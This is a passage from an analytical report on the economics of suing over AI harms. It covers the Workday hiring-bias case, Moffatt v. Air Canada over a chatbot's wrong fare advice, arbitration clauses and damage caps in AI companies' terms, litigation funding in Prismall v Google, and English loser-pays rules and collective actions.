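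Testing the model requires data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that they could not see Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because she found that Workday did not control them. The plaintiffs had already asked some of those customers, who had referred them to Workday. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. If that becomes standard practice, claimants will have to pay to repeat tests that the defendant has already done.

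SafeRent has limited use as a precedent for grouping claims. Kelley certified the two classes only for the settlement, and her order bars anyone from citing it as evidence that the claims could have gone to trial as class actions.

A chatbot is harder to challenge in this way because it can treat every person differently. If a letting agency's chatbot dealt with 50,000 renters and allegedly discouraged those with vouchers, a court might have to go through the conversations one at a time to decide who was misled. Those renters would have asked different questions, the chatbot might have answered the same question differently on the same day, and some of them would have rented elsewhere regardless.

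The class looks much more plausible if the agency had given the chatbot a standing instruction to discourage voucher holders, because every renter's claim would then depend on that instruction. Lawyers who want a class therefore have reason to challenge a system's design or training rather than its individual outputs, even when the outputs caused the harm.

They can also look for a law that bans using a tool regardless of its result. An applicant in Massachusetts sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews assessed by AI software, which he alleged judged applicants' honesty, among other things. He argued that this amounted to a lie detector test, which employers there may not require. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview has a claim, and the court doesn't need to decide who would have got the job.

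### When nobody can tell who lost the job

Some discrimination is visible in the totals but not in any one person's case. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs, and a hiring filter passes 240 of them when a fair one would pass 300. The filter has wrongly kept 60 people off the shortlist, but it rejected 760 in all, and a fair filter would also have rejected 700 of those.

Running everyone through a fair filter may not identify the 60, because many filters can be equally fair and accurate, and each might pass a different 300 people. If a language model does the scoring, the same CV may pass once and fail the next time. Each rejected applicant has only about an 8% chance of being one of the 60, so if all 760 sued separately and each had to show that bias was probably the reason they were rejected, all of them would lose.

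A court that heard their claims together could work out the total loss and divide it among them. If the 60 lost places cost an average of $10,000 each in pay, the company would owe $600,000, or about $790 for each rejected applicant. Most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and the 60 would get far too little, but the company would pay for the harm it did. In *United States v. City of Miami* (1999), a federal appeals court required a similar division among police officers when nobody could tell which of them would have won promotion.

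Courts have generally been reluctant to do this for injuries such as cancers linked to a chemical. In *Wal-Mart*, the Supreme Court also rejected a plan to calculate back pay from a sample of the women, which it called "Trial by Formula". But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it allowed statistics that each worker could have used in a separate suit. An applicant suing alone could certainly use statistics to show that a filter is biased, but using them to show who should be paid is more doubtful.

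Even if a court agreed to divide the money, a quarter of $600,000 would be $150,000, which might not cover the experts' fees. A case like this is realistic only if the company has to pay the lawyers separately.

### Who can sue under the new AI laws

States have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. It put the rule into its existing human rights law, so a rejected applicant can file a charge with the state, then sue and recover legal fees. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the same month, lets an injured user claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees from the defendant. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a narrower rule in Connecticut, where employers have been unable to use AI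 as a defence to a discrimination claim since October 2026.

By contrast, Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. California's law on the most advanced AI models likewise lets only the attorney general seek penalties for safety violations, although an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue and recover attorney's fees.

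Leaving enforcement to officials avoids the risk that lawyers will file weak claims to collect fees, and an attorney general doesn't have to find a client or certify a class. But officials have limited budgets and can change their priorities, as the EEOC did. Penalties also do little for the people affected. New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on automated hiring tools, but a rejected applicant gets none of that money.

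## A chatbot's wrong advice on an air fare: small losses and arbitration clauses

Some governments run small-claims systems that people can use cheaply and without a lawyer. Jake Moffatt used such a system in British Columbia to win C$812.02 from Air Canada over a mistake by its chatbot.

In November 2022, Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in Ontario, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for about C$1,640 and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

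Moffatt claimed C$880 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which operates online. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, and people don't need a lawyer to use it, according to BC 211's *Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)*. The tribunal's *Fees* page lists C$75 for filing a claim of this size online and C$50 for a decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Rivers decided the case on written evidence, without a hearing. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Two C$10 addition errors left the damages C$20 too low.

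Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

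### Why the claim was worth bringing

Moffatt proved the chatbot's mistake with a screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal neither information about how the chatbot worked nor the contract terms it was relying on, so nobody had to hire an expert. An airline with test results showing that its chatbot was nearly always right would have been harder to beat, because the claim depended on proving the airline careless. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, and courts don't have to follow it.

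The tribunal usually makes the loser repay the winner's tribunal fees but, according to Clicklaw's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Fees*, it orders one side to pay for the other's lawyer only in extraordinary cases. Moffatt therefore risked C$125 to win about C$650. Leaving aside the time it took, the claim was worth bringing if the chance of winning was above 16%. Hiring a lawyer would have made no sense, since a lawyer quoted in BIV's *The not-so-small costs of small-claims actions* (2017) tells clients with small claims to expect legal fees about as large as the claim.

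An award like this gives a company little reason to be more careful if it has made the same mistake many times. Suppose the chatbot had misled 10,000 customers, costing each of them C$650, and ten of them filed claims and won. Air Canada would pay about C$8,000 for C$6.5 million of harm. If fixing the chatbot cost C$50,000, paying the few who complained would be cheaper.

Air Canada doesn't seem to have made that calculation. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, it admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. His complaint seems to have been enough to prompt that response. The bad publicity after the ruling probably cost the airline more than C$812.

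### What American users have agreed to

American consumers can also take small claims to court without a lawyer. But the terms they accepted when they signed up often rule out a class action, which could make a company pay for all 10,000 mistakes.

An arbitration clause commits both sides to take disputes to a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, instead of a court. They can appeal the arbitrator's decision only on very narrow grounds. A class-action waiver is a promise to bring claims only as an individual. Companies usually combine the two.

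The Supreme Court greatly strengthened these clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The case began with about $30 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free, according to Super Lawyers' *How ‘Our Terms Have Changed’ Affects Class Action Settlements*. California's courts had refused to enforce class waivers in standard consumer contracts when a company was accused of cheating many people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode this rule.

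Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver even though it made the claim uneconomic. A restaurant alleged that American Express had broken competition law. Proving it would have taken an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, and the most any one business could recover was $38,549. The majority held that the law guaranteed the right to pursue the claim but did not guarantee that doing so would be worth the expense. The ruling is a serious obstacle for small AI claims that are covered by such a waiver and need an expert.

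Not all AI companies have taken advantage of these rulings. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Grok chatbot. It also includes Microsoft's consumer agreement for Copilot. Microsoft (2026) summarises the latest changes to that agreement.

| Company | Date of terms | Where disputes go | Class actions |
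|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force 1 January 2026 | "final and binding arbitration", or small claims court | "prohibited" |
| Anthropic | In force 8 October 2025 | "state or federal courts located in San Francisco" | No waiver |
| Google | In force 30 July 2026 | "federal or state courts of Santa Clara County" | No waiver |
| SpaceXSI | Updated 27 October 2026 | Courts in two Texas counties, or arbitration if that clause fails | Users waive the right to "bring, join, or participate" |
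| Microsoft | In force 30 September 2026 | "Binding Arbitration" | "Class Action Waiver" |

OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few are likely to read the opt-out terms or expect a dispute.

Caps on damages can matter as much as the choice of court. OpenAI limits what it owes a user to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is $100 or six months' payments, Google's is $200 or a year's payments, and SpaceXSI's is $100 or whatever the user has paid. All four caps apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's and SpaceXSI's don't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a court upheld OpenAI's cap, someone who lost $650 by relying on the free version of ChatGPT could recover at most $100.

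SpaceXSI also requires users to bring federal claims within a year of the event, where the law permits. People may need longer than that to discover a novel harm and find a lawyer with a theory of liability.

People who have agreed to a waiver can still file a class action. In May 2026, Austin Skaggs filed one in California alleging that Grok shared users' data with other companies, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The company has to ask the judge to enforce its terms, and it will often succeed. In ABA Journal's *If you want to sue X, it has to be in Texas*, law professor Brian Fitzpatrick notes that courts usually enforce clauses that require suits in a particular place.

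Courts don't require much evidence that a user agreed. In *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc* (Bennett, 2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a mobile game whose sign-in screen stated that players accepted the terms by tapping "Play". The trial judge had found the notice too inconspicuous and refused to send the players to arbitration, but the appeals court reversed.

But a company can lose its right to arbitrate by waiting too long to invoke it. Advertisers sued Meta in 2018 for allegedly exaggerating how many people their Facebook ads could reach. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics*, Meta asked for arbitration only after seven years in court, and the judge refused in December 2025.

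### People who never accepted the terms

The largest AI class actions so far have come from people who had no such contract with the company they sued. The authors in *Bartz* sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded, and their claim didn't depend on whether they used Claude. Most people in Clearview's database had probably never heard of Clearview. The Tumbler Ridge victims are suing over someone else's ChatGPT account. An AI company with a class waiver may therefore have more reason to worry about small losses to strangers than about the same losses to its customers.

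Job applicants can sometimes keep their claims in court, as Derek Mobley has after applying to employers that used Workday's software. But an employer can ask people to waive their right to a class action when they apply, as OpenAI does in its *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*. If most employers did this, suits like Mobley's would be much harder to bring.

The chatbot death cases are easier to keep in court than most users' claims. In California, a wrongful death claim generally belongs to the relatives, who never accepted the chatbot's terms, and minors can cancel most contracts. Adults who survived are in a weaker position because OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services.

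### Filing a thousand arbitrations at once

Lawyers have used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them through mass arbitration, in which hundreds or thousands of customers file separate claims over the same issue at the same time. Arbitration providers charge the company a fee for each case, often much more than they charge the consumer.

Suppose 1,000 customers each claim $500, and the company's arbitration fee is $2,000 a case. The company would owe $2 million in fees to contest claims worth $500,000. It would lose less by paying every claim in full, even those without merit. DoorDash faced nearly $12 million in filing fees after about 6,000 of its couriers filed claims, and it tried to avoid arbitration. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them.

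Mass arbitration has since reached AI products. *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration* (2026), a page on which lawyers recruit clients, invites Microsoft 365 subscribers to claim over a price rise that came with the Copilot assistant. The lawyers allege that Microsoft hid a cheaper plan without AI until people tried to cancel. Joining is free, and the lawyers take a percentage if they win. The price rose by about $3 a month, but the lawyers think the claims could be worth $500 or more under the consumer laws of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

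Companies have rewritten their terms to reduce the fees. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims against OpenAI within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. A thousand claims would need 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000. At $2,000 a set, OpenAI would pay $40,000 and could afford to contest the claims. Microsoft also handles related cases in batches. Since September 2026, it has required both sides to try mediation on all the remaining cases after each batch, at Microsoft's expense.

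Batching also helps customers somewhat, because their lawyer can prepare one hearing for 50 people. But it covers only those who sign up. If the company had overcharged two million people and 1,000 joined, the other 99.95% would get nothing.

In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce ticket buyers' agreement to arbitrate under rules that let decisions in a few early cases bind later claimants who had no say in them. OpenAI's rules look easier to defend because each batch of claims has its own hearing.

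### Whether arbitration is bad for consumers

Arbitration can suit someone with a substantial loss that nobody else shares. If a chatbot's mistaken answer costs a customer $5,000, there may be no class to join, and a hearing by video is quicker and less intimidating than a trial. OpenAI also promises not to seek its legal fees from a user who loses unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Defenders of arbitration add that class actions often pay people very little, and that mass arbitration lets lawyers extract settlements for claims that nobody has examined.

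The best-known evidence supports both sides. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published a study of disputes over credit cards, loans and similar products. In cases filed in 2010 and 2011, it found 32 consumers who won money from an arbitrator on their own claims, averaging about $5,400 each. Class settlements paid at least 34 million people about $32 each. But consumers filed only about 25 arbitrations a year for claims of $1,000 or less, so people with small losses usually had no realistic alternative to a class action.

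The study covered financial products rather than AI, but a $30 loss is no more worth pursuing alone when a chatbot causes it. Arbitration has a further disadvantage when the harm is new. Rivers's decision is public, so the next customer misled by a chatbot can read and cite it, but arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind anyone else. If SpaceXSI's fallback clause applies, neither side may even reveal that the arbitration took place, unless the law requires it. A hundred users could win on the same point without the next user or their lawyer finding out.

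### Suing with help from an AI system

AI tools could make it cheaper to bring the claims that lawyers turn down. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, imagine a man whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost him $500 and an AI tool $10. With the lawyer, he would lose $450 even if he won. With the tool, the claim is worth bringing if his chance of winning is above 20%.

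That example leaves out the filing fee, which becomes the main expense once legal help is almost free. At the British Columbia tribunal, where losing costs a claimant C$125, Joe would need about a 77% chance of winning for a C$50 claim to be worth filing. Cheaper legal help is much more useful to someone with a loss as large as Moffatt's.

Joe also risks a court penalty, which he may not know about. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees after he filed a brief in which most of the cited cases did not exist. With a 60% chance of winning, Joe's claim is worth $20 after he pays for the tool. A one-in-500 chance of a $10,000 penalty would cancel out that $20.

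There is still little evidence from real cases on whether people without lawyers win more often now that they can use AI. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred court decisions about material that AI had invented, many of them involving people without lawyers. His list can't show how often AI helps, because a judge has little reason to mention a correct citation. In 2025 NBC News described a Californian tenant, Lynn White, who used ChatGPT and another AI tool to fight her eviction and won on appeal, but individual successes like hers are also weak evidence of a wider change.

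Better tools would still leave most small losses uncompensated unless far more people filed. In the Air Canada example, if one in a hundred misled customers sued instead of one in a thousand, the airline's bill would rise from about C$8,000 to C$81,000, or just over 1% of the harm. If half of them sued, the airline would have to take notice, but their cases could double the tribunal's workload. HiiL's *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) puts the tribunal's output at about 5,000 cases a year.

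## NHS patient records and DeepMind: loser-pays and litigation funding in England

Jake Moffatt risked C$125 by suing Air Canada. In England, outside the small-claims system, someone who sues a large technology company and loses can have to pay millions of pounds for the company's lawyers. Andrew Prismall, a former patient of the Royal Free Hospital in London, was able to sue Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people because a litigation funder backed the case.

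In September 2015, the NHS trust that runs the Royal Free and two other hospitals agreed to share patients' records with Google, without asking or telling the patients. DeepMind received up to four years of past records and a live feed of new ones. It was building Streams, an app to warn doctors that a patient might have acute kidney injury.

The High Court's *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023) records a Google doctor's evidence that the alerts came from a standard NHS decision tree, which involved no AI. But the contract allowed wider uses of the data, and in October 2015 the companies sought ethical approval for a project that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury. They say they never pursued that project and used the records only for Streams.

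The Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, found in July 2017 that DeepMind's processing of the 1.6 million records to test the app had not fully complied with the law. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data. The Commissioner obtained a formal undertaking from the trust about its use of data but had no power to order compensation, so patients who wanted money had to sue.

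### A claim that had to fit everyone

English courts have no general opt-out class action for damages. One person can represent others without asking them, but only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. This rules out damages that a judge would have to assess person by person.

Prismall first sued under data protection law, in September 2021. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, alleged that Google had secretly tracked about four million iPhone users. ITPro's *UK Supreme Court blocks £3.2 billion class action against Google* puts his claim at an estimated £750 a person. To avoid individual assessments, Lloyd sought the same sum for every user for loss of control of their data. The court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for financial loss, injury or distress,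 but not for loss of control alone. It also held that deciding whether a particular user had suffered more than trivial harm required looking at what Google had done with that user's data.

Prismall dropped his claim in January 2022. In April he filed a new one for misuse of private information, a separate wrong for which English courts had already awarded damages for loss of control. This wrong covers only information that a person can reasonably expect to keep private, and the intrusion must be reasonably serious. Both sides agreed that each of the 1.6 million patients needed a realistic chance of proving both points.

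Mrs Justice Heather Williams therefore tested the claim on the weakest case the class might include. She imagined someone who had gone to hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and perhaps left before seeing a doctor. The patient had already posted about the visit on social media. This patient's record held a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the medical problem. DeepMind had stored it securely for up to a year, nobody had looked at it, and the patient had suffered no distress.

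An audit had found an average of more than 100 electronic messages per patient in the data, but Williams had to ignore this because it wasn't true of every patient. She dismissed the case in May 2023, holding that her hypothetical patient had no realistic claim. Even a valid claim would have brought no more than nominal damages. DeepMind had to receive and prepare the data before Streams could start, so only the extra months of storage would have counted.

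Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, describes the "same interest" test as "one out all out". The patients would no longer have the same interest if their lawyers relied on detailed or sensitive records, but the claim was worth almost nothing without those records.

The Court of Appeal agreed with Williams in December 2024, mainly because some patients would have made their own information public. Google had pointed to newspaper interviews with two patients, including Prismall, who had talked about his liver transplant while supporting an organ donation campaign. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the judges called this argument "not an attractive one" because Google had taken the data for its own commercial purposes, but they accepted the legal point behind it. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024), a barrister's commentary, observes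 that a representative claim can now fail even over information that 99.9% of people would keep private.

Both courts left open whether individual patients could win. But the usual time limit for a claim is six years, and the data feed had ended more than seven years before the appeal ruling. A patient with a modest claim might have used the small-claims track, where losers rarely pay for the winner's lawyers. Even a winning patient would therefore usually have to pay their own lawyers, which is a serious problem in a case against Google.

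Lord Leggatt's judgment in *Lloyd* had suggested that a representative could first ask the court to declare that a company broke the law, and people could then claim their own damages separately. Neither Lloyd nor Prismall tried this. As Leggatt recognised, winning the first stage would bring the funder no money. Funders needed a lump sum for the whole group, and a representative could claim one only by leaving out the facts that made the strongest claims valuable. Clifford Chance's *Is this the end of the road for data privacy class actions* (2023) reports that claimants also abandoned similar cases against YouTube and TikTok.

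### What the funder could gain and lose

Prismall's funder was part of Litigation Capital Management (LCM), the company that stopped backing new cases in 2026. Neither the amount it invested in his case nor the share it was promised appears to be public. Prismall's lawyers never told the court how much they thought each patient should receive.

This example therefore uses assumed figures. A funder spends £5 million on the claimants' lawyers, and the defendants run up £4 million of costs that the loser must pay. If the claim succeeds, the funder gets its £5 million back plus a return, R. If it fails, the funder loses £9 million. If the chance of winning is p, the funder breaks even when pR = (1 − p) × £9 million.

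| Chance of winning | Return needed if the funder bears adverse costs | Return needed if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | £6 million | £3.3 million |
| 30% | £21 million | £11.7 million |
| 10% | £81 million | £45 million |

At £100 a patient, the 1.6 million patients would recover £160 million. A funder entitled to 30% would receive £48 million, so the case would be worth backing if its chance of success were above 16%. At £1 a patient, the funder would receive £480,000 and would need a 95% chance. The ruling that damages would be trivial was therefore enough to make the case worthless to an investor, even if Prismall had won on everything else.

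A funder can lose a lot of money when a claim fails. In another case, Litigation Capital Management reported in *Judgment Delivered in Commercial Litigation Claim* (2025) that it had invested £9.9 million of its own money, and one of its funds another £6.1 million, in a claim that its client lost. At the time of the ruling, the company valued its own stake at £26.5 million. Several defeats contributed to a total loss of £41 million that year and put the company's survival in doubt, according to Legal Futures' *Litigation funder’s share price crashes as case losses stack up*.

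Funding a claim for hospital patients was also unusual for LCM. Its chief executive, Moloney (2025), told the Civil Justice Council, which advises the government on civil courts, that "sophisticated and commercially astute corporations or investors" bring the vast majority of funded claims. A company suing over a broken contract can usually show what it lost, and an investor can value the claim without waiting for the courts to settle a new point of law.

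### Who pays the winner's lawyers

Funders can also be liable for the winning side's costs. In November 2022 the High Court made LCM a party to Prismall's case for costs purposes only, so that Google could seek a costs order directly against it. Wedlake Bell's *Thomas Barnes & Sons plc v Blackburn with Darwen Borough Council* explains that a funder that controls a case or stands to benefit from it will ordinarily have to pay these costs if the case fails. According to New Law Journal, the backers of Excalibur, a company that lost a very large claim over oil fields in Kurdistan, were liable for nearly £32 million.

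Prismall and LCM lost twice, so under the general rule they would have owed Google a large part of its reasonable costs. Neither the amount nor how they divided it appears to be public.

Losing a privacy case can cost claimants millions of pounds. In July 2026 Prince Harry, Elton John and five others lost a case against the publisher of the Daily Mail after an 11-week trial. New Law Journal's *Prince Harry costs battle could go on for years* (2026) reports that the judge ordered them to pay £9.54 million as a first instalment. He also lifted the requirement that costs be proportionate, so the final bill could be much higher.

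Claimants and funders can insure against this risk after a dispute has begun. If the case fails, the insurer pays the adverse costs up to a limit. The premium is often due only if the case succeeds, which helps claimants who have no money at the start. But insurers, like funders, have to judge the odds, so a type of claim that no court has ruled on will be expensive or impossible to insure. The limit may also be too low, a danger that Sellers illustrates with the Daily Mail case in *Prince Harry given one week to pay share of £9.5m*.

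Insurance can also be unfair to defendants. Legal Futures' *Judge warns over ‘risk-free’ litigation under DBA backed by insurance* describes a failed claim against the supermarket Lidl, in which the claimant had both insurance and a percentage-fee agreement with its lawyers. The judge thought such a claimant has reason to make the case expensive for the other side and refuse sensible offers. He suggested people who bring weak or speculative claims on these terms should pay more of the winner's costs. Like the American *Dague* rule, this would also discourage claims that are weak only because they are new.

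People with physical or psychiatric injuries rarely need this insurance, because England's one-way rule usually protects them from paying the defendant's legal costs if they lose. The rule was part of a bargain in 2013, under which defendants who lost injury cases no longer had to pay the claimant's insurance premium. Most of these defendants had insurers, who dealt with thousands of claims and seldom recovered much from claimants who lost, so giving up those costs was cheaper than continuing to pay the premiums.

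Privacy claimants never got the same protection. Their opponents include individuals and small publishers as well as Google, and some claimants are rich. Ministers considered protecting them but decided in 2018 only to let successful claimants keep recovering their insurance premiums. That concession covers misuse of private information but not pure data protection claims, so Prismall's second claim was better than his first in this respect. It helps only people who can find an insurer. In *Brown v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2019), a police officer sued over misuse of her personal data and added a claim for psychiatric injury. The Court of Appeal held that a mixed claim like hers gets no automatic protection, and that the judge decides how much of the costs she must pay.

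### When Florida tried loser-pays

England has had loser-pays for centuries, so there is no recent period without it to use for comparison. Florida adopted the rule for medical malpractice claims in 1980 and dropped it in 1985. The economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder used insurers' reports on roughly 10,000 closed claims to compare those under loser-pays with those under the American rule.

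In articles published in 1990 and 1995, they found that claimants dropped more of their claims under loser-pays. Those who carried on won more often at trial, received larger jury awards and got larger settlements on average. Defendants also spent more on the cases that went to trial, which fits Shavell's view that loser-pays raises legal spending.

Hughes and Snyder concluded that the rule had discouraged weak claims and improved the quality of the rest. Their results support that, but they don't show that the claims people gave up were without merit. Suppose 50 claimants each have a 60% chance of winning and another 50 each have a 20% chance. If all of them go to trial, 40 win. If loser-pays deters 40 of the weaker group, the success rate rises from 40% to 53%, but only 32 people win. The other eight get nothing, even though they were wronged and could have proved it. If the weaker group's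 odds were low only because their kind of claim was new, the courts would also lose most of their chances to decide whether it was valid.

The study has other limits as a guide to AI cases. The insurers' files left out injured people who never made a claim. Florida excused losing claimants who were too poor to pay, so a stricter rule might have deterred more claimants. Lawyers could also estimate the odds in malpractice cases from experience, so the effect on people suing over a new technology would probably be larger.

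Florida's doctors had lobbied for loser-pays but later supported its repeal. When they lost, they had to pay the patients' lawyers, sometimes enormous sums, but when they won, they often could not collect from the patients. Google would have had the same trouble collecting from Prismall if LCM had not funded his claim.

### A ruling about lorries

Two months after Williams rejected Prismall's claim, the Supreme Court made it harder to fund almost any group claim in England. In *PACCAR*, lorry buyers wanted to sue manufacturers over a price-fixing cartel, and their funders were to receive a percentage of the damages. Mondaq's *Commercial Court provides route to enforceability for litigation funders following PACCAR* explains that the majority held such a deal to be a "damages-based agreement" under English law. These agreements have to meet detailed rules that Parliament wrote with lawyers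 in mind. Funders had assumed that the rules did not apply to them, so many existing contracts turned out to be unenforceable.

Funders rewrote their contracts to claim a multiple of what they had invested instead of a share of the damages, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal accepted that approach. A multiple can be worse for claimants when a case ends in a small settlement. Suppose a funder has invested £5 million and the claimants recover £25 million. A 30% share would cost them £7.5 million, while a fourfold return would cost them £20 million and leave them £5 million. If they recovered £200 million, the 30% share would cost them £60 million and the multiple still only £20 million.

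A government bill to reverse *PACCAR* lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new government waited for the Civil Justice Council, which recommended reversal in 2025, and promised that December to legislate. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not include a bill. *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits* (Rose, 2026) reports that on 3 September the justice minister Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that the government would act "when parliamentary time allows" and was still looking for a suitable bill. No bill appears to have followed by early December 2026. The government also plans light regulation of funders but has given no details.

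In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled how funding had helped Alan Bates. The Post Office had blamed Bates and hundreds of other people who ran its branches for missing money, relying on accounts from its faulty Horizon software, and had prosecuted many of them. Bates and 554 others sued with a funder's money, and the judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The case is probably the best English example of a software harm that would not have reached court without an outside investor. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs.

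Some defendants think funders encourage claims that should never start, citing *Lloyd* and *Prismall*, but the Civil Justice Council was not convinced, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Litigation Funding*. Both cases were expensive failures, but Lloyd won in the Court of Appeal before he lost in the Supreme Court, so his argument was hardly frivolous. Funders also have little reason to back a claim they expect to lose unless the damages would be huge, as they would have been in *Lloyd* at £750 for each iPhone user.

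### Turning a privacy harm into a competition claim

Since 2015, people in the UK have been able to bring opt-out damages suits over breaches of competition law in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal can award one total for the whole class without working out what each member lost. A claimant in Prismall's position would have avoided the "lowest common denominator" problem there, so funders and lawyers have good reason to look for ways to base other complaints about technology companies on competition law.

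Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, is bringing a competition claim against Meta on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users, alleging that it abused its dominant position by requiring them to hand over more personal data than was fair in order to use Facebook. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected her first version in 2023 but allowed a revised one in February 2024. That June it also approved a claim by British websites and apps over Google's advertising technology, and MLex's *Google fails in appeal bid over trial approval* (2024) reports that Google then failed to get permission to appeal. In October 2025, Apple lost an opt-out trial over its App Store commission, and damages could reach £1.5 billion.

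The Royal Free patients would have struggled to bring a claim like Gormsen's, because they would have needed to show that Google or DeepMind dominated a market and had exploited that position. In 2015 DeepMind was new to healthcare, and the patients weren't its customers. Recasting a harm as an abuse of dominance works best for customers and users of the largest companies. A start-up that trained a model on the same hospital records could have harmed patients' privacy just as much without having any market power.

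These suits are also expensive, with claimants' budgets often £20 million or more, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Swifter, simpler, stricter* reports that some respondents to a government call for evidence said a claim must now be worth at least £500 million to attract a funder. A fourfold return on £20 million would take most of a £100 million award but only 16% of a £500 million one. For the Royal Free patients' claims to total £500 million, each would have needed to be worth more than £300.

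In July 2026 the government proposed to let lawyers bring these suits for a percentage of the damages, which the law has banned since the regime began. The consultation ran from 17 July to 25 September, according to BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026). New Law Journal's *Funding for opt-out claims under consultation* (2026) reports that ministers had heard that relying on funders made the regime "vulnerable". A law firm that invested its own time could reduce that reliance. But few English firms could carry a £20 million case for years without being paid. The class representative would still need someone to cover adverse costs, because a percentage fee pays only for the claimants' own lawyers.

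Parliament had banned these fees because it feared an American-style litigation culture, and businesses still raise that objection. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) stresses the need for safeguards if the ban is lifted, including a judge's approval of the agreement when the case is certified. It welcomes the government's separate proposal for a stricter certification test, which would require the tribunal to find that a claim had sufficient prospects of success and was proportionate, after weighing its costs against its benefits. Critics of the current system can cite a rail fares case in which a train company agreed to pay up to £25 million but passengers claimed only about £216,000.

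Claimants' representatives worry more that the regime will be lost or made harder to use. Hausfeld, a law firm that brings such cases, argues in *DBT call for evidence opt-out collective actions* (2025) that the regime is often the only practical way for consumers and small businesses to get compensation, and that weakening it would let big companies act "with impunity". In *Collective response* (2025), a network of class representatives adds that private suits have become more necessary and more expensive. It blames weak enforcement by the UK competition authority and the loss, after Brexit, of European Commission investigations, which used to establish wrongdoing that claimants must now pay to prove themselves.

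The stricter test could particularly hinder new theories like Gormsen's. Her first attempt failed because the tribunal was not satisfied with her method for estimating users' losses, but she was able to fix it. Under an early test of prospects and cost, a claimant with an untried theory would have to spend more before knowing whether the case could start, and the tribunal would have to predict how an unsettled area of law will develop. A claim that copies an earlier success would pass much more easily.

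Another option is to allow opt-out suits outside competition law, so that lawyers don't have to present every harm as a competition problem. Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* argues for this, naming data protection among the candidates. In 2021 the government decided against letting non-profits bring data claims without each person's permission. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is now looking at opt-out suits for consumers and took initial views until 30 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Law Commission to consider introduction of opt-out consumer class actions regime*. A consumer regime might cover people who pay for a faulty AI product, but it would not obviously cover hospital patients whose records an AI company obtained from the NHS.

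## Meta's AI training on European users' posts: suits by consumer associations

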